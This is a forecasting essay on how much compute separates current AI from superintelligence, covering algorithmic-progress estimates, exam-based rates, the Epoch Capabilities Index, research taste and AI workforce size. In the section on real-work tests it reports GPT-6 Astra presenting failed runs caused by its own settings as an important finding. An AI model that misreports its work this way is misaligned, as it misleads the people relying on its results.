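Jones trained all his Hex programs with the same method, so he could compare them by physical compute alone. But language model developers change their methods with nearly every generation, so a forecaster who uses language models to estimate SDs per OOM also has to estimate how much compute the new methods save. Any error in the estimated savings carries over into her figure for SDs per OOM.

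### The compute-equivalent gain

The usual measure of a better method is its compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement with the old method. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined it for techniques that developers apply after a model's main training. The calculation has three steps:

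1. Take a family of models that share the old method but differ in training compute, and fit a curve of benchmark score against compute.
2. Find the new model's score on that curve, and read off how much compute the old method would have needed to reach it.
3. Divide by the compute that the developer actually used for the new model.

Suppose the old family of models scores 30% when trained with 10²⁴ operations, 50% with 10²⁵ and 70% with 10²⁶. A new model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 70%. The old family needed 10²⁶ operations to reach that score, so the gain is a factor of 10, or 1 OOM.

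The method becomes unreliable as scores approach 100%, because the curve flattens there. If the old family follows a standard S-shaped curve, a two-percentage-point error in the new model's score changes the estimated gain by about a quarter when the score is near 50%, but by a factor of four when it is near 95%.

Epoch AI used this method on OpenAI's o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o with less than 20% more training compute. Epoch AI fitted the curve to OpenAI's GPT models and found that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Epoch AI also found gains of roughly 10 times for other early reasoning models and on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH and a mock AIME exam), but its estimates for Anthropic's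 Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times.

Part of this gain comes from thinking longer, which takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to longer thinking and half to better training, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each.

The gain also depends on the test. For one version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA. Reasoning gave essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked. A model can therefore be an OOM ahead of its predecessor in mathematics and level with it at something else. A single figure for its effective compute is an average over the tests someone chose, which rarely include anything like planning a research program.

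### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually want the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. They call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data.

The older figure, a factor of about 3 a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). That paper covered only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, the main phase in which a model learns from text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures, a guess of about 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 from a paper on AI prices. But the paper on prices tracked the falling cost of running models, not of training them, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

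Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate about 6 times a year. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one capability scale, and then related capability to training compute:

> Capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute with an unchanged method, and *b* reflects the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each family shared a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

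> e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Only 12 models determine *k*, and the results differ by model family. Two families give 4 or 5 times a year, and the third gives 20. Including statistical error, the range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The disagreement also affects comparisons between particular models. On this scale, GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4. With the Llama 2 value of *k* (0.20), a developer would need 190 times the compute (2.3 OOMs) to make that gain. With the Llama 3.1 value (0.12), the developer would need 6,300 times the compute (3.8 OOMs). Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

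The highest estimate, a factor of 16 to 60 per year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took a series of capability levels and tracked how quickly the least compute used to reach each one fell. The median across levels was a factor of 16 per year and a weighted average was 57, but the rates for single levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000. In one case, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach a level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though nobody had improved algorithms that much in a week. When Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and another model that a critic considered inefficient, the average fell only to 44.

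The figure is probably high mainly because Scher measures catch-up, meaning how little compute developers need to match a capability that someone has already reached. They can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with about 3% of the compute. A company building the most capable model has no better model to copy, so I wouldn't use a catch-up rate to estimate the distance to superintelligence. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate for a similar reason. Scher's overall guess for catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

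Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of a 10-fold gain per year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. This figure includes gains from later stages of training, such as training for reasoning, which the 2024 paper left out.

Developers' methods differ so much in efficiency that it isn't clear whose should count as the current one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that developers differed by up to 61 times, or 1.8 orders of magnitude, in the compute they needed for the same capability. The improvement that all developers shared over the study period was much smaller, at 7.5-fold.

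### How the estimate changes the exchange rate

According to Genewein and colleagues, the physical compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, or 0.6 OOMs. The table uses that rate and an assumed gain in AI ability of 1 SD a year, and changes only the estimate of algorithmic progress. The last column uses the 10-SD gap between the best member of a profession of two million and the AI Futures Project's threshold for superintelligence.

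| Algorithmic progress (times per year) | Growth in effective compute (OOMs per year) | Exchange rate (SDs per OOM) | Distance for 10 SDs (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (older work) | 1.1 | 0.93 | 11 |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 1.4 | 0.72 | 14 |
| 10 (Epoch AI) | 1.6 | 0.62 | 16 |
| 16 (Scher, median) | 1.8 | 0.55 | 18 |
| 60 (Scher, weighted average) | 2.4 | 0.42 | 24 |

The distance more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, but AI would cover it in ten years in every row if that row's pace of progress stayed constant. A forecaster who overestimates algorithmic progress overestimates both the distance and the speed, and the two errors cancel in the time estimate.

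They don't cancel if she takes the two numbers from different sources. She would get 4.5 years by combining the top row's distance with the bottom row's speed, and 22 years with the opposite combination. This is easy to do by accident, because authors often quote an exchange rate without saying which estimate of algorithmic progress it depends on.

The errors also stop canceling if algorithms and chips no longer improve in the same proportions as before, which forecasters expect to happen once AI does the research. If algorithmic progress became ten times as fast and physical compute kept growing at 4 times a year, AI would gain 5.0 SDs a year under the top row's assumptions and 7.7 under the bottom row's. This difference is smaller than the one between the exchange rates.

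The rates from brains and from Hex avoid this problem, since they compare brains or programs of roughly the same design. But a forecaster who uses one of these rates still needs an estimate of algorithmic progress to convert the distance into years.

### Time horizons and circular estimates

The AI Futures Model also uses METR's time horizon to measure capability. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

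*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how earlier models, including Davidson's, estimated the training compute needed for AGI from comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Model instead uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. It simulates past progress, assuming no contribution from AI, to get the effective compute at each date. It then matches this to the time horizon of the models released around that date, and extends the relationship until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder.

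Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures Model's developers, puts the required horizon at about 130 years of work. METR's longest tasks take a person roughly 16 hours, so the extension covers about 14 doublings with no data. The conversion to OOMs is also uncertain within the measured range. In the AI Futures Model, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is 4 OOMs, but the average *k* from Ho and colleagues gives 2.7.

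Forecasters want to use effective compute to predict ability, but they often infer effective compute from ability. Suppose that each OOM of compute adds 5 points to a test score under the old method. A new model trained with the same compute as an old one scores 10 points higher, so by definition it has 2 OOMs more effective compute. If a forecaster then divides the 10 points by the 2 OOMs, she gets 5 points per OOM. She would get 5 whatever the new model scored, because she used the old method's 5 points per OOM to calculate the new model's effective compute.

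She can avoid this by measuring effective compute on one set of tests and ability on another. She could then learn something from the exchange rate, because it could turn out higher or lower than she expected. In practice the two sets are rarely independent, because both tend to include mathematics and coding, where developers work hard to improve their models.

The AI Futures Model avoids this simple circularity because its simulation calculates effective compute from estimates of chips and research effort. But it still matches effective compute to time horizons by date, so as long as progress continues at its past pace, counting OOMs is little different from counting months. Using OOMs changes the forecast only when the pace changes, and the forecast's accuracy then depends on the model's estimate of past software progress.

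### When the old method can't catch up

Using a single figure for algorithmic progress assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small Transformers, the design used in current language models, and small LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's compute advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ operations to 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's reading of the results.

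Gundlach and colleagues' figures, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 models, imply a total gain of a factor of 3,360 since 2012, or 2.1 per year. Most of it comes from switching to Transformers and then training them with far more compute. The total is uncertain because the extrapolation goes about five OOMs beyond their largest LSTM runs, but the experiments show that the gain depends on scale.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method the forecaster compares against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that share one recent improvement, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with ordinary Transformers, every model in the series has the same twofold advantage, so measured algorithmic progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, the advantage grows by 63% a year. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and the models gain 1 SD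 a year, the exchange rate for the same models is 1.7 SDs per OOM of effective compute when measured against ordinary Transformers and 1.2 when measured against LSTMs.

This also casts doubt on adding orders of magnitude from algorithms to those from chips as if they were interchangeable. If past efficiency gains came largely from scaling up a few good designs, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might not be able to repeat them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, and concludes that time horizons must grow in proportion to compute.

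Better data may be an exception. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared model designs and training text from 2019 with recent ones in small experiments, and found that most of the improvement came from the text. Epoch AI adds that AI kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

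In some cases the old method might never match the new one, however much compute it used. A Go program that only learns to predict human moves, for example, could level off near the best human play. The second step of the calculation would then have no answer, so the gain from self-play would be infinite. For language models, Epoch AI notes that there isn't enough text for a pre-training run many OOMs larger than those of 2025, so a very large compute-equivalent gain refers to a "purely fictional hypothetical".

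Forecasts of superintelligence depend on hypothetical comparisons of compute. Forethought expects another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of efficiency gains between the automation of AI research and the limits of software. Measured against the methods in use at the start, a gain of 16 OOMs means matching what those methods would achieve with ten million billion times the compute, which nobody could check. If researchers found a fundamentally better approach, the same advance might count as more than 10 OOMs measured against the old method but only a few measured against the new one.

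A forecaster can make the unit easier to measure by comparing each method only with the one just before it, at a scale where developers have used both, and multiplying the gains together. Statisticians build price indexes in a similar way when the goods people buy change. But an OOM would then refer to a different method at each stage.

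## Gains in human terms from one language model generation to the next

Language models can take the same exams as people, so a forecaster can measure how far a new model has moved up the human range and divide by the growth in effective compute. This is the most direct of the five anchors because it measures earlier versions of the systems she wants to forecast. It is also the main source of Greenblatt's figure of 1.2 SDs per OOM.

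### From exam percentiles to SDs

Greenblatt's main comparison in his Redwood Research essay is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. On the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 puts GPT-3.5 at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 83rd. On a normal curve, the 40th percentile is 0.25 SDs below the median and the 83rd is 0.95 SDs above it:

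> Gain: 0.95 + 0.25 = 1.2 SDs

These figures are for GPT-4 without image input, because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images. That makes the comparison fairer, but it lowers GPT-4's scores on exams with diagrams.

GPT-4 took about 10 times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also probably too small to make the best use of its training compute, which made it cheaper to run but less capable. Greenblatt therefore estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute, a gap of 1 to 1.5 OOMs.

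The table applies both ends of that range to all five of his exams. The GRE is a graduate school admissions exam, and AP Calculus is an advanced high school exam.

| Exam | Gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 (SDs) | SDs per OOM if the gap is 1.5 OOMs | SDs per OOM if the gap is 1 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT reading and math | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| GRE quantitative | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| LSAT | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
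| GRE verbal | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| AP Calculus | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Average | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Greenblatt sums this up as around 1 SD per OOM, with big error bars. At the average rates, the 10 SDs from the best human to superintelligence would take 8 to 12 OOMs. The SAT alone would give an estimate of 20 to 30 OOMs, and AP Calculus alone would give 5 to 8. Every row compares the same two models, so uncertainty about compute can't explain why the exams differ by a factor of four.

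Some of the difference comes from how exam results are reported. AP Calculus has only five grades, each covering a band of percentiles. GPT-3.5 got the lowest grade, which covers up to about the 7th percentile, and GPT-4 got one covering about the 43rd to the 59th. Depending on where the models fell within those bands, the gain could have been anywhere from 1.3 SDs to well over 2.

Near the top of an exam's score distribution, a small gain in percentile is a large gain in SDs. Going from the 96th to the 99th percentile is a gain of 0.6 SDs, while going from the 50th to the 53rd is a gain of less than 0.1. Greenblatt warns that his GRE verbal figure may be too low because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum score.

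### The first reasoning models

Greenblatt also compared o1-preview, o1 and o3, the reasoning models that OpenAI released between September 2024 and April 2025. He used Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students. On both, each model was about 1 SD better than the one before.

Greenblatt's compute figures here cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct answers. OpenAI said that o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1. Greenblatt thinks it plausible that o1 used a similar multiple of o1-preview's compute, which again gives 1 SD per OOM.

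He notes that these equal steps fit the SD model better than the rank model. If a model starts 1 SD above the median and each OOM improves its rank by a factor of 20, the first OOM would add 1.4 SDs and the second 0.9. This difference is real but hard to detect from only two steps measured to the nearest SD.

An OOM more reinforcement learning can require much less than an OOM more total training compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that successive models each use 100 units of compute for pre-training, and 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units for reinforcement learning. If each step adds 1 SD, the first SD requires 9% more total compute and the second requires 82% more. The third requires 5.5 times as much, because reinforcement learning then uses most of the compute.

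Early reasoning models may therefore have gained ability with unusually little extra compute. Dividing their gains by the growth in total physical compute would give a very high rate, but that rate would fall once reinforcement learning was no longer a small part of training.

### What exam scores leave out

Exam questions and answers circulate online, so a model may have read some of them during training. This contamination probably helps the newer model more, because larger models tend to memorize more of their training text. It would cancel out of the forecaster's subtraction only if it raised both models' scores by the same number of SDs. If leaked questions had lifted GPT-4 from the 76th percentile on the LSAT to the 83rd, for example, they would account for a fifth of its gain.

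Developers can also raise a model's benchmark scores without copying any questions, by training it toward the benchmark. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to teaching students to the SAT. A model trained this way may improve a lot on that kind of question and much less at anything else.

Exam takers are not a random sample of the public. Most LSAT takers have been to college and want to be lawyers, and students qualify for the AIME by doing well in an earlier contest. Ability varies less within these groups than among the public, so a standard deviation (SD) is a smaller step, and a gain of 1 SD on the AIME may be a smaller improvement than a gain of 1 SD on the SAT. The groups' high average ability doesn't distort the measured gain between two models, because it shifts both models' positions equally.

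Most of the exam evidence also comes from the middle of the human range. On the LSAT, the step to GPT-4 raised scores from slightly below the median to about 1 SD above it, but the forecast starts around the best human, at 5 SDs. Greenblatt expects slower progress near the top, where his rank model implies about 0.6 SDs per OOM, half his usual rate.

The reasoning models kept gaining about 1 SD at a time in contests for very able people, which is evidence against such a slowdown. But a computer can check contest answers automatically, so developers could train the models on huge numbers of similar problems, which they can't do for most of a research director's work.

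### Why the series can't simply continue

Repeating Greenblatt's calculation for the models of late 2026 would require figures for their training compute and exams on which they don't all reach the top of the scale. Both are hard to find.

Leading developers have also stopped publishing training compute. Epoch AI's benchmark data include no compute figure for Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4o, both from 2024. GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵. That range spans more than a factor of five, or about 0.7 OOMs, while GPT-4 is only 1 to 1.5 OOMs from its predecessor.

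Epoch AI found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute beyond 10²⁴ operations. The analysis covers models from 2023 and 2024 with known or estimated compute, and their scores vary widely around the trend. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42%, while GPT-4 scored 33% with about 20 times the compute.

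Comparing models that share a training recipe removes much of that scatter. The largest Llama 3.1 model used 4.8 times as much compute as the 70-billion-parameter version and scored 51% on GPQA, compared with 45% for the smaller model. That is a gain of about 9 points per OOM, but the figure is rough because each score has a standard error of two or three points. It also can't be converted into SDs, because GPQA has no table of percentiles for a large human population.

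### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A forecaster can get around the ceiling on any one test by combining many. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 264 models across 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's documentation. A statistical model estimates benchmark difficulty and AI model ability together, so two AI models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. When older benchmarks become too easy, harder ones extend the scale.

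Before fitting the index, Epoch AI adjusts benchmark scores for known errors in the questions and rescales them so that random guessing scores zero. It leaves out models with fewer than four scores and takes each remaining model's best result across settings, such as how long the model may think. The index therefore measures a model's best performance, which may be better than what a typical user gets.

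Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By October, Fable 5.1 was at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a model's score can evidently change by a couple of points between editions. In November, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which its *Publications* describes as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

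The best score rose by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI itself estimated the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI doesn't publish an exchange rate between the index and compute, but a forecaster can make a rough one from Ho and colleagues' work, which uses a similar scale. They put GPT-5 1.05 units above GPT-4. The ECI gives GPT-4 about 126, so the same gap is 24 points. They also found that a model gains 0.168 units each time its compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 0.39 units per OOM:

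> 24 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 23 ECI points per unit
>
> 0.39 × 23 ≈ 9 ECI points per OOM

The highest and lowest results for the Llama families give a range of about 6 to 11 points. At 9 points per OOM, a rise of 14 points a year means that effective compute has been growing by about 1.6 OOMs a year. That matches the growth implied by Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, although the two estimates aren't independent.

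The index still can't be used to estimate SDs per OOM, because no people have been scored on it. A gap of 14 points is large compared with past differences between models, but nobody knows whether it equals half an SD of human ability or three.

For the same reason, the index understates how uneven AI is by human standards. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, a difference of about five months of progress. These scores compare it with other models, which tend to have the same strengths. If every model were brilliant at contest mathematics and poor at planning, each could still score about the same in both.

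### Faster progress since reasoning models

Progress on several of these measures has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well the curves predicted the later part.

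On every measure except WeirdML, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the data don't determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. But the other measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

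The acceleration's effect on the exchange rate depends on whether the forecaster also revises her estimate of effective-compute growth. Suppose AI was gaining 1 SD a year while effective compute grew by 1.1 OOMs a year, a rate of 0.9 SDs per OOM, and then began gaining 2.5 SDs a year. If she attributes the change to better training methods, her estimate of effective-compute growth rises to 2.75 OOMs a year and the rate stays at 0.9 SDs per OOM. If she keeps the estimate at 1.1 OOMs a year, the rate rises to 2.3 SDs per OOM.

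Ten SDs would take 11 OOMs in the first case and 4.4 in the second, but four years in both. The first treatment follows the definition of effective compute. Under the second, someone might conclude that superintelligence had become a much smaller technical step, when only the speed had changed.

### Checking the rate against real work

The exam-based rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM can be tested against the models released since GPT-4. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute ordinarily grows by about 1.2 OOMs a year, which comes to a little over 4 OOMs between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The ECI conversion gives about the same figure. At the exam-based rate, models should have gained about 5 SDs over that period. GPT-4 was already 1 SD above the median LSAT taker, so its successors should now be around 6 SDs above, better than the best person in a profession of two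 million.

That isn't true of their work in general, though it may well be true of their ability to answer exam questions. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Its staff judged the results by the standards they apply to one another. The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues say that if a person had submitted the work, employees would have had to reject or revise it on every task.

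In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

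In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

A score of 65% doesn't place a model at a particular point on the human scale, because the requirements it met may have been the easy ones. But ordinary competent employees meet the standard, and they are far less than 6 SDs above the median of their profession. Either models gain fewer SDs per OOM at this kind of work than on exams, or they started much further behind at it. The difference matters because starting further behind would delay human-level AI without increasing the distance from there to superintelligence.

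Repeated measurements can help separate the two explanations. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's work. When the benchmark came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

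A forecaster can convert these shares into standard deviations (SDs) if she assumes that the gap in quality between the AI's work and the professional's is normally distributed across projects. A share of 2.5% then puts the AI's average 1.96 standard deviations of that gap below the professional's, and a share of 15.8% puts it 1.0 below. On this assumption, the AI gained about 1 SD in less than a year, and another gain of that size would make its work at least as good as the professional's on half the projects.

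This looks more like a late start than slow progress. But these SDs measure variation between projects, not people, so they can't be compared directly with the exam figures. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software, which probably explains some of the gain. Matching a typical freelancer is still well short of matching the best one.

### The research-taste slope

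The AI Futures Model needs a rate of this kind for research taste, called the "taste slope", which is how much AI's taste improves for a given amount of progress. AI Futures Project treats it as a major influence on the speed of takeoff. There is no long record of taste scores for successive models, so the group bases the slope on how quickly AI has moved through the human range in other areas. The slope therefore depends on the same assumption as Greenblatt's rate, that AI will move through the human range in research about as fast as it has elsewhere.

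The table shows what different rates would imply, using the model's assumption that each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. The middle two rows use the low and high ends of the range from Greenblatt's exams. A top researcher is 3.1 SDs above the median one.

| SDs of taste per OOM | OOMs from the median researcher to the top one | Improvement in taste per OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2 | 1.2 times |
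| 0.8 | 3.9 | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 times |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 times |

The slope also helps determine whether AI research can keep accelerating through better taste alone, without more chips. As a field advances, new ideas get harder to find, so each OOM of progress takes more research than the last. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each OOM takes less time than the one before.

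Suppose that each OOM takes 1.5 times as much research as the previous one. If the slope is 0.8 SDs per OOM, each OOM improves taste by a factor of 1.4, which is too little to keep up, so progress slows down; if the slope is 1.2, the factor is 1.6 and progress speeds up. The 1.5 is made up, but the example shows how an uncertainty of half an OOM in the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could determine whether a takeoff speeds up or slows down.

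The starting level of AI's research taste also matters. The AI Futures Project expects AI to progress faster from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher if it already has good taste when it automates coding. Exam scores don't measure taste, and the direct evidence suggests that AI's taste is behind that of experienced researchers. In Baig and colleagues' TASTE benchmark, Fable 5 picked the better research proposal less often than experienced researchers did. In Epoch AI's tests, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

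Neither result measures the slope, which would require scores from several generations of models on the same test of taste. Even then, the early scores would be hard to use, because a model with no taste gets half the pairs right on a test like TASTE by guessing. The first few generations could therefore improve a good deal at research and still score close to 50%.

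## Dividing compute between better, faster and more numerous systems

A distance in standard deviations describes the ability of a single AI system. But a company that gains an order of magnitude of effective compute can also use it to run more copies, run each copy faster, or let each copy think for longer. Two companies that have covered the same distance could therefore have very different AI workforces, and a forecast based only on quality leaves out much of what they have gained.

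### Greenblatt's workforce

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt picks one way to divide an extra order of magnitude of compute, which is to run 3 times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed and raise quality by about 1.2 standard deviations. He guesses that a company that has just automated AI research could run 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed. He gets the speed by multiplying factors of 3 for working around the clock, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination and 2 for varying how much compute each step gets, then rounding the product down from 60.

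The table shows what happens after 6 OOMs. The number of parallel workers is the number of instances multiplied by their speed.

| | At full automation | After 6 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 200 times |
| Parallel workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Quality compared with the best human | 0.5 to 1 SD below | about 6 SDs above |

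Greenblatt rounds 3⁶ up from 729 to 1,000. Without rounding, the company would have about 15 million instances and 2.8 billion workers. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in his starting guesses. Either way, he expects such a workforce to outcompete the whole world at any task limited mainly by thinking.

He gives several reasons for not putting all the compute into better systems. Some work benefits more from having more systems than from having smarter ones. A company that wants to fit several generations into a year also has to keep its training runs short, which favors smaller, faster models.

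The split may overstate the gains, though. A model trained with ten times the compute takes about three times as much compute to run. By the same arithmetic, a training method that is ten times as efficient lets a developer match the old model with one about a third of the size, which triples the number of copies but doesn't improve quality. To gain 1.2 SDs as well, the developer would have to reduce the compute needed to run each copy in some other way.

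Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to run open models by a factor of about 3 a year. But that figure is for a fixed workload, so it doesn't show that quality can rise at the same time. In Greenblatt's main comparison, both quality and running costs rose. OpenAI charged about 20 times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5. Greenblatt calls his split speculative.

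If he is right, a distance in SDs leaves out large gains in the number and speed of systems. Reaching the AI Futures Project's bar of 10 SDs above the best human would take about 8.3 OOMs at his rate. By then, a company that started with his workforce would have about 190 million instances, each running at 320 times human speed.

### When copies can replace quality

Extra copies help most with work that divides into independent parts, such as testing thousands of settings for a training run. Results on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks from METR, illustrate this. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* describes how METR's researchers expected early agents to stop improving quickly. A single long attempt did level off, but the best result from many short attempts kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Picking the best attempt was easy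 because the agents could see their scores as they worked.

When a problem depends on one hard insight, running more copies helps only if a copy has some chance of finding it. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance and the attempts are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a thousand copies succeeds, and with ten thousand copies success is almost certain. However, copies of the same model tend to miss the same ideas, so their attempts are not fully independent.

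To benefit from more attempts, someone also has to recognize the right answer. METR (2026) cites results showing that AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. The last thousandfold increase in tries only about doubled its success rate. METR also cites work by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who found that when answers can't be checked automatically, common methods of choosing among them stop improving after several hundred attempts.

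Genewein and colleagues argue that it seems highly improbable that a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack basic concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. They still think that large groups of AI systems might get far beyond human level even if no single system could, but they leave open which problems such groups could solve.

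Most research mixes both kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means to divide their work and combine the results. Automation could increase the number of researchers so quickly that dividing and combining their work becomes the main limit.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes a similar point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

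> Overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project 100 times as fast. The whole project becomes only 4.8 times as fast, and even infinite speed on that 80% would make it only 5 times as fast. Running each copy faster reduces the time a long chain of reasoning takes, which extra copies can't do. But neither faster copies nor extra copies can speed up an experiment that has to run for a week.

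### Copies and the bar for superintelligence

Running more copies counts directly toward the threshold that Genewein and colleagues set. For a group of 20,000 experts, that threshold is 200,000 person-years of work done in one year instead of ten. Greenblatt's company could do a million person-years of work a year at full automation, before it gained another OOM. Each instance would take 73 days to do ten years of one person's thinking.

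The distance to this kind of superintelligence could therefore be close to zero for work that divides easily. The AI Futures Project instead bases its threshold on the quality of the work, and the same company would be more than 8 OOMs short of that threshold.

The company wouldn't pass Genewein and colleagues' test on labor alone, because an ASI has to win at virtually all tasks. Greenblatt's instances start near the top in AI research and similar fields, but may be much weaker elsewhere. A human organization also benefits from having people with different skills, and nobody knows how far a group of near-identical models can match that benefit. But AI systems can share information much faster than people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, so the organization would need fewer layers of management.

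### Spending more compute on each task

A company can let each copy use more compute on a task (test-time compute) instead of running more copies. In 2026 tests reported in *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents token budgets ranging from small to very large and measured how their success changed on tasks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics and health care.

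Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in one cybersecurity suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI concludes that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

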